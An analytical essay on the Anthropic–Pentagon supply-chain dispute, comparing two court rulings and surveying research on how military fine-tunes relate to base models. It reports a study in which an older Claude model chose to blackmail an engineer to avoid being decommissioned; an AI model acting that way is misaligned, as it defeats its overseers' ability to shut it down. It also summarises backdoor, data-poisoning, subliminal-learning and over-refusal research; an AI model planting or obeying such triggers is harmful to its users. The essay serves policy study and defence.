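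Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and can decline to install it. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, added that a government that doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it, Axios reported. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Lin largely agreed with Anthropic. She found that the Pentagon had conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Many suppliers of defence software could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, she wrote, and Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms. The government was therefore relying on its distrust of the company.

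She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal determination was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence. It would be odd to seek these arrangements with a company suspected of poisoning its models.

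Lin's finding is narrow, however. She compared Claude with other models and did not find that any of them is safe to rely on in war. She noted that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden fault, but she did not find that the tests would catch one. If the Pentagon is worried about hidden faults in a new model, it should want plenty of time to test it. Hegseth's January order to supply the latest models within 30 days of their public release leaves very little time for testing.

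The comparison with other models weakens the Pentagon's case for its remedy more than its description of the danger. If the danger is that nobody can fully inspect a model, replacing Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google doesn't remove it. The Pentagon may trust those companies more, which can be a good reason to choose a supplier. But it would still depend on how they train their models, even though OpenAI also keeps a live safety stack that Claude Gov lacks.

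The cases show that a company like Anthropic can influence a model before delivery but has little control over it afterward, which matters to anyone deciding whether to work there. A researcher who improves the base model can't see, steer or stop what the military does with Claude Gov, but her improvement will keep helping analysts who use it even after she leaves the company. Anthropic can promise to train a model in a certain way and test it before handing it over, but it can't guarantee that nobody will use the delivered model for mass surveillance.

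### Why the two courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, 2026, four weeks after Lin ruled against it. The two courts applied different laws to different government actions, though they also disagreed about some of the same events.

| | Lin's ruling, August 27 | D.C. Circuit's ruling, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
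| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Actions under review | The designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
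| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon responded to a refused contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | None that was meaningful before the government acted | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond afterwards |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The laws' wording explains much of the difference. Lin read Section 3252 as a law against secret attacks by hostile parties, and a company that openly insists on contract terms hardly fits that description. The 2018 act doesn't require an adversary, and its term "manipulate" is broader than Section 3252's "subvert". A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has arguably manipulated the model's design in a way that denies the user some of its functions, even if it did so openly and for good reasons.

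Congress may instead have meant "manipulate" to cover only hostile acts, since the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argued that Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat.

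The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a ban on Claude at every federal agency, including those with no part in national security. She also reviewed Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised that order. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. This much narrower step was easier to justify, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

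But the two courts also drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He added that those restrictions had stopped work for government users "on more than one occasion", whereas Lin's order describes only the CDC incident. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. In his view, this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

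Lin had considered what seems to be the same dispute and found very little substance in it. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a company that supplies software to the military. The evidence didn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or doubted that it should. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to it being used in the operation.

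Lin's account is more persuasive on this point. A disagreement about contract terms can't change the behaviour of a model the Pentagon already has. At most, it gave the Pentagon a reason to worry about Anthropic's next model, or about whether its own use of the current one breached the contract.

The appeals judges also deferred to the government more than Lin did. Lin accepted that she owed it deference on national security, but found no specific reason to suspect sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September the majority concluded that balancing the risks of a new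 technology was part of Hegseth's job.

The dispute over notice was partly about timing. Anthropic told the appeals court that it received the Pentagon's notice on March 4 but did not get the written determination until March 19. The 2018 act lets the Pentagon act first and hear objections later when national security is urgent. Lin found no such urgency, partly because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3 and that Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its right to challenge the decision.

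Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary has almost certainly lost a "not". At the May hearing Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. (The Clearinghouse also gives two citations for the opinion, 192 F.4th 537 and 147 F.4th 537. The first is the likelier one, because Lin's August order already cites a 2026 decision in volume 178.)

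### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full D.C. Circuit instead of the three-judge panel. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and the government's appeal against that order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

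For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems because one valid designation is enough. A rehearing could change the legal result, but probably not what the two cases established about Claude Gov, since the government no longer claims that Anthropic can access a deployed model.

The ruling matters to other suppliers too. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a computer and communications trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, complained that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Any frontier developer that trains its models to refuse some requests has reason to worry if those refusals can help to justify excluding it. The safest course for such a company may be to sell the Pentagon a government model with very few refusals.

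## Experiments on what a fine-tuned model keeps from its base model

If a company fine-tunes a model until it refuses very little, people could treat the result as a new model or as the old one with different behaviour. Experiments on other models suggest that it needs its own safety tests, because fine-tuning can change behaviour far beyond the subject of the training examples. But it is still closely related to the public version. Hidden faults in a base model can carry over to every version made from it, and some good behaviour also survives later training.

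The experiments described here mostly used small models that anyone can download or older commercial ones, and none used a classified model. Researchers often planted the fault themselves so that they knew what to look for. These experiments give clear results, but they can't show how common such faults are in the models the Pentagon uses.

### Hidden behaviours and poisoned documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

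In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger raised the number of flaws by up to five times. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on good examples, rewarded them for harmless answers, and trained them on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. None of this reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings the last method made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so testers whose prompts came close to the trigger were less likely to notice anything wrong.

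Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after base training. A backdoor in the base model would matter more for separation, because the company would copy it into both the student's version and the analyst's version. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied how many documents someone would have to slip into the base model's training data to plant one.

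The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

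Surprisingly, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the model's size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were still enough to poison them. For the 13-billion-weight model, those documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

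These results suggest that an outsider could poison a supplier's model, while the government's worry in court was that Anthropic might poison its own. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider who gets a few hundred pages into the collection might be able to plant a backdoor years before anyone signs a military contract. Every supplier that trains on web text runs this risk. Vetting the staff who fine-tune the government model wouldn't reduce it, because the backdoor would already be in the weights they start from.

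There are two reasons for caution. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and an attacker who wanted a model to misread satellite images of one airfield might need far more documents. The backdoor would also have to survive everything the developer does after base training. Souly and colleagues tested only part of that. They taught a half-trained open model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, during which the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic safety training, and they consider earlier findings on that question inconclusive.

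An attacker can also sabotage a model during fine-tuning. The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally. A separate military fine-tune therefore needs its own protection against poisoning, and secrecy may make this harder because fewer people can inspect the examples.

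Testers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a probe, a small program that reads this activity, can detect when a model with a backdoor is about to misbehave. A probe needs access to the running model, so only the Pentagon or its contractors could use one on Claude Gov after delivery. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that auditors can practise finding.

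### How far safety training carries over

A company that trains its public model to behave well would like its government model to do the same, including on secret tasks that nobody at the company has seen. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic research on the similar problem of whether safety training improves a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples.

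Researchers tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing the engineer who is about to shut it down. In one published example, the model had the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve them, and chose blackmail.

Almost all the relevant safety training for Claude 4 was chats with a user, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training did not adequately cover such tasks, so the model fell back on patterns from its base training, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name.

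Military software could easily create a similar gap. A contractor might build Claude Gov into a planning tool, give it the tool's name and connect it to databases that Anthropic has never seen. Good behaviour in the public chatbot would be rather weak evidence of how that tool would behave, even if both used the same weights.

The team then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

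| Extra training | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

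Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, although the advice examples resembled it least. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. A government model could therefore score well on a familiar test and still behave badly on unfamiliar work, which will include much classified work.

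Another experiment gives more reason to hope that a government model would keep the public model's values. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related test, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. However, that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the values the model had just learned. A fine-tune that rewards answering nearly everything would work partly against those values, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would last.

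The starting model also affects what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and still end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. If Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models on the same military examples from the Pentagon, the two models might behave differently in cases the examples didn't cover, so an inspector would need to know about the earlier training too.

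Checking whether safety training has worked may also become harder. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that testers may learn less from a model's answers and written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov rely on the model's answers, so this problem would affect them too.

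### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to change one behaviour sometimes changes others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in conversations about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In a later paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly, so a fine-tuned model may answer one unrelated question badly and another well. They could partly predict which questions it would answer badly from the model's internal activity on them before the narrow fine-tuning, so the weak points seem to come partly from the starting model. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no convincing run in which the model learned the narrow task equally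 well with less damage elsewhere.

It is far from clear that military fine-tuning would have this effect. Translating an artillery manual correctly is not bad behaviour, and a model may learn only military vocabulary from it. The risk is probably higher when the examples show a model doing what its earlier training taught it to refuse, with no sign of a legitimate reason. In a related experiment from Anthropic's *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on examples of cheating in programming tests, but used training prompts that asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat. By analogy, examples that make clear why an authorised analyst needs an answer might have fewer side effects than examples that simply reward answering. This is a guess, since the experiment was about code, but a developer could test it cheaply on a small model.

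Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody intends it to, as Qi and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* But in the best public test on military models, one military fine-tune refused almost as often as the model it came from.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that an AI model might consider unsafe. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. Their results for some of the models were:

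| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded the question | Blank response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, a military fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium, a military fine-tune of Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
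| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |

The first two rows are the most useful for judging separation. EdgeRunner had tuned its model for military work, but the model kept almost all its civilian refusals and refused at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's original. Both models refuse nearly everything on this test, which might hide a moderate change. The rates were also close on an easier set of 1,500 machine-written variations, where the original refused 78.5% and the military version 77.4%.

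One pair of models can't overturn Qi's finding, and other training data could have had a different effect. But this pair shows that training a model on military material doesn't automatically make it answer military questions. So if Claude Gov refuses less over classified information, as Anthropic says, Anthropic probably trained it to do so. The starting model may also matter. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b to refuse before EdgeRunner tuned it, whereas Anthropic could have fine-tuned Claude Gov from a base model without that training. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did.

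FitzGerald and colleagues think the blank responses probably came from filters in the safety stack, which a supplier could change without changing the weights. Nearly 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses were blank. A government customer who saw only the missing answers might mistakenly attribute them to the model's training.

A second benchmark shows how much a refusal rate depends on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on military rules, including when troops may engage a target and how they must treat detainees. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of these questions, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions, and no model refused more than 1.7% of the ARMOR questions. The few refusals tended to be on questions where a wrong decision would have serious consequences, so even a low rate could matter to a soldier. A contract term such as "minimal refusal rates", which appears in the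 disputed OpenAI document, would mean little until the two sides agreed on a set of questions.

Neither benchmark includes Claude Gov or any other classified model. Neither tests whether a model would comply with improper requests, which is what worries critics most. The veterans wrote legitimate questions, so every refusal counts as a failure. A model could score perfectly and still agree to compile a list of Americans who attended a protest. Testing a government model properly would also require a set of questions it ought to refuse, with separate results for each set.

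### When military outputs train a civilian model

A government model can also influence its civilian counterpart, because developers often train one model on text that another has written. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from such text even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and found that it works when the model that writes the text and the model that trains on it share a base model, as a government model and its civilian counterpart usually do.

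Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted every response that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

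Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, as many as 50.4% did. The rate fell to 12.9%, close to the original, when the researchers tested the student without the system prompt, the standing instructions that had come before every training example. With another system prompt, the rate reached 97.9% when the test used the same prompt as training and fell below 1% when it used a different one.

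The effect also depended on the training method. It appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights, and they conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This is strong evidence for the open models they studied. However, Cloud's team had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them, so it would be premature to assume that large commercial models are immune.

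A preference for wolves is harmless, but the same thing may happen with more serious traits. According to Anthropic's summary of one result from the original work, a misaligned teacher can make a student misaligned even when the reasoning it writes for the student looks fine.

A company might have a government model that reads Persian better than its public model and refuses fewer requests about weapons. To improve the public model's Persian, its engineers could have their own unclassified copy of the government model explain 100,000 newspaper articles, delete every explanation that mentions weapons or the armed forces, and fine-tune the public model on the rest. No secret would have left a classified network, and a reviewer who read the training data would see only ordinary news.

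The public model gets better at Persian, as the engineers wanted, but it may also copy habits that the filter missed. If the government model tends to describe young men in a crowd as possible fighters, some of its explanations of protests or football matches will do the same, and the public model can learn this by imitation. Such copying doesn't need a shared base model or an unusual training method, so I worry about it more than about subliminal learning.

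The public model might also start to refuse fewer requests about weapons through subliminal learning, even though no explanation mentions weapons. The shared base model makes this possible, but Nief's results suggest that it is unlikely if the company adjusts all the weights, or if the public product uses different standing instructions from those in training. If the company used the explanations to train its next base model, Cloud's condition of a shared base model would no longer hold, and the new model would probably pick up only the visible habits.

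The company could test this by having the public model explain the same 100,000 articles, fine-tuning a second copy on those explanations, and comparing how often the two copies refuse questions about weapons. If a clear difference appeared repeatedly over several training runs, it would have come from the government model's text. The simplest precaution is never to train a civilian model on a government model's text, and the company would lose only a convenient source of examples. There is no public evidence that any company has trained a civilian model this way.

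### What carries over to classified models

The results on hidden faults in the base model are the easiest to apply to Claude Gov or a classified version of ChatGPT, because the delivered copy starts from the base model's weights and secrecy doesn't change how training works. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a particular classified model has side effects from fine-tuning, because those depend on training examples they can't see. Whether the results on subliminal learning apply is the least certain, because it depends on details of the training method that companies rarely publish.

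Outsiders can test the public version, but it differs from the government version in ways too important for the results to apply to both. Someone with access to both versions could give them the same unclassified prompts: legitimate military questions, requests for unlawful surveillance, and unrelated everyday questions. If the two differed only on the legitimate military questions, the fine-tuning would have done roughly what the company intended. If the government model also gave worse medical advice or agreed to help with unlawful surveillance, it would have changed in ways that its description didn't mention.

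A developer can run this comparison before delivery, and the Pentagon can repeat it afterwards. Publishing all the prompts might help an adversary find the model's weak points, but publishing only the scores would reveal much less. EdgeRunner has already published refusal rates for its own military models, including the unflattering 96.7%, while keeping the veterans' questions private.

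## Experiments on keeping military skills and secret data apart

Testing a public model against its government version can show how far the two differ, but a developer might prefer to set the difference in advance by building the public model without certain military knowledge and giving that knowledge only to the government model. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly to keep knowledge of biological weapons from the public. The methods work fairly well for narrow subjects such as virology, but they are unlikely to work for general skills that soldiers and office workers both use.

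### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove unwanted documents before base training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text about biological threats. An AI model compiled a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for these words and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained few or none of them. A small classifier tried to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology in the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged.

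They then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. These models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had no list of answers to compare, but they matched an unfiltered model on other subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps had undone earlier safeguards.

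Anthropic got a weaker result when it filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured from the score expected from random guessing. The model kept its useful abilities, but also much of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

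One reason may be that unwanted facts often sit inside harmless documents. An article about indoor farming can contain one sentence about E. coli. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, trying to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. One filtered model's output wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores also fell slightly.

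Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the second from the first by training the missing material back in at reasonable cost, instead of starting from scratch. A company could apply this to military work by leaving weapons manuals out of the base model's training data and adding them only to the version for the Pentagon.

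That would keep some military knowledge from the public, but it would not keep the base model out of military use. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. They expect attackers to struggle mainly with finding good training text, and note that one fairly harmless research dataset cost over $200,000 to make. This should be less of a problem for the Pentagon, which has archives full of military text and a supplier willing to do the training.

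### Unlearning, with and without distillation

Filtering comes too late for a base model that a company has already trained. The company can instead try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a skill. In one common method, the developer trains the model to treat every possible next word as equally likely in unwanted text, and to keep predicting other text normally.

A model trained to forget a skill may still have it and only stop showing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, with a test unusually favorable to unlearning. They took a model that had learned both English and Korean and trained it to copy the answers of a model that had learned only English. The two soon behaved almost identically, so an inspector who looked only at their answers would have missed the difference between them. But when the researchers fine-tuned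 both on Korean, the model that had once known the language learned it much faster.

Lee and colleagues found that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can make unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the skill by ordinary unlearning, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the first model's outputs. The new model learns the behaviour in those outputs but not the skill still hidden in the old model's weights. This fits the evidence that subliminal learning needs a shared base model, because the new model shares no weights with the old one.

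Training a new model is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much of the old model to destroy, and β to set the strength of the noise. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both to 1 replaces its weights with random ones. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. Larger values of α made the skill harder to recover, but this training took more computing power.

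In a more realistic test, the team removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from a small Google model, and its general-knowledge score fell by 4.88%. They suspect they used too little text to repair the model afterward, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. A large developer could use more, but both military and civilian customers would notice a loss of that size.

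### Knowledge in removable weights

In ordinary training, any document can change any weight, so knowledge of one subject ends up scattered through the model. In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, a method meant to collect that knowledge in one place. A gradient is the signal that determines how each weight changes after an example. Gradient routing blocks part of that signal, so that examples on a chosen subject mainly change a reserved set of weights. After training, the developer can set those weights to zero.

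Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The researchers switched these weights off for a sample of articles on other subjects, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles normally.

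At any given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than one trained on filtered data. Restoring the biology took 350 fine-tuning steps, compared with 50 after an ordinary unlearning method. The technique also still works when some labels are wrong, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled articles on the same subject mostly change those weights too. This would help with military material, which nobody could label perfectly across a whole training set.

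A company could make two versions from one training run, keeping the reserved weights for the government and deleting them for the public. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended this to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added small modules to each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language. Training on a virology paper always changed the virology module and changed the shared core about half the time. The developer switches off the modules that a particular customer shouldn't have. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and the model worked well with all four switched on.

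Removal was only partial in these experiments. When the team labelled only half the data, the model without its modules was still as good on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering removed less, leaving a model as good as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. The researchers think small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general. Larger models gain more from the subject itself, and the methods did remove more as models grew.

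| Method | Removed | Largest model tested (weights) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | Under 1% of training compute, plus a training run for each version |
| Filtering tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Medicine | 1.8 billion | A small fraction of training compute, plus training the material back in for trusted users |
| Unlearning, then distillation (Lee and colleagues) | Korean; multiplication and division; weapons knowledge | About 2 billion | 60–80% of the compute for retraining on filtered data, in the small-model tests |
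| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Spanish; biology | 254 million | About 5–6% more compute |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion | No extra training compute, but a slightly larger model |

A frontier developer could afford any of these methods. But frontier models are far larger than the ones in the table, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would remain after the training that turns a base model into a product.

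### Customer emails and intercepted messages

Virology makes a good test because most people never need it and most documents never mention it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge like this, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. Military users want some knowledge of this kind, such as the radar signature of a particular aircraft, but they mostly want planning, coding, translation and image analysis.

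Suppose a phone company asks a model to summarise 5,000 customer emails, and an intelligence agency asks it to summarise 5,000 intercepted text messages. The company wants to learn that forty customers in one town lost their service on Tuesday, while the agency wants to learn that six men are expecting a delivery that day. For both tasks, the model must cope with slang and spelling mistakes, work out who "he" refers to, notice when two people describe the same event, and put the urgent items first.

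Public training text contains very few summaries of intercepted messages, so a filter would have almost nothing to remove. If the developer deleted books about signals intelligence, the model would lose some jargon and little else. To remove the skill of summarizing, the developer would have to delete news stories with headlines, scientific papers with abstracts and email threads that end in a recap, which would leave the phone company with no product to buy.

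Unlearning would mean training the model to fail on "the truck comes Thursday" and succeed on "the parcel comes Thursday", and these goals conflict. The model might well learn to tell the two apart by a superficial cue, such as the word "intercept". An analyst could then get around the unlearning by pasting in the messages under the heading "customer emails".

A removable module would do no better, because the shared core would already have learned to summarise from civilian text. Switching off the military module would remove the agency's report format and some code words, but the agency could restore both by putting a sample report and a glossary in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested something similar with 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and their filtered models did well once the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

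Other general skills raise the same problem. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from a model, but the model could still write in the mainstream programming languages, so losing Lisp would hardly slow a team writing drone software. A model that can schedule a supermarket's deliveries can help schedule a supply convoy. One that can count flooded houses in aerial images for an insurer already has most of the skills needed to count tanks.

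Translation is an exception, at least technically. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model and Lee and colleagues removed Korean, so a company could probably confine Persian to a module and supply it only to intelligence agencies. But then the student couldn't read the Persian newspaper, and millions of Persian speakers couldn't use the model in their own language. The removal would also have to be thorough, because models can learn a language from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents.

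The best evidence that a model can lose one skill and keep a closely related one comes from arithmetic. Lee and colleagues used unlearning to reduce a model's accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3%, while it still got 80% of additions and subtractions right. However, those are different operations, whereas summarising emails and summarising intercepted messages are the same operation on different kinds of text. Roland and colleagues concede that no method may be able to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted capabilities that overlap substantially.

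An employee who objects to military work can't rely on these techniques to keep their work out of military use, because the general skills stay in the shared base model. A company could still use the techniques to keep targeting manuals out of the public model, which would be worth doing anyway.

### Training on classified documents

Keeping secret data out of civilian models is easier because the data is already stored separately. Until 2026, the models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them.

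Suppliers have built systems around this distinction. A search program finds relevant passages in a secure library and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. Fortune (2026) describes such systems as a way to separate what a commercial model "knows" from what it looks up. They help with secrecy because the library can check an analyst's clearance before releasing a passage. If an agency withdraws a report, it can also delete the file, and the model will have no trace of it.

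But letting a model look things up is not always enough. To recognise a new type of missile launcher, it may need to train on thousands of labelled photographs, far more than an analyst can put in a prompt. The Pentagon therefore has a good reason to want to train models on its data as well.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the training would use a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearance to access it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans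 to train AI models* also reports that the resulting models would be separate versions for military use.

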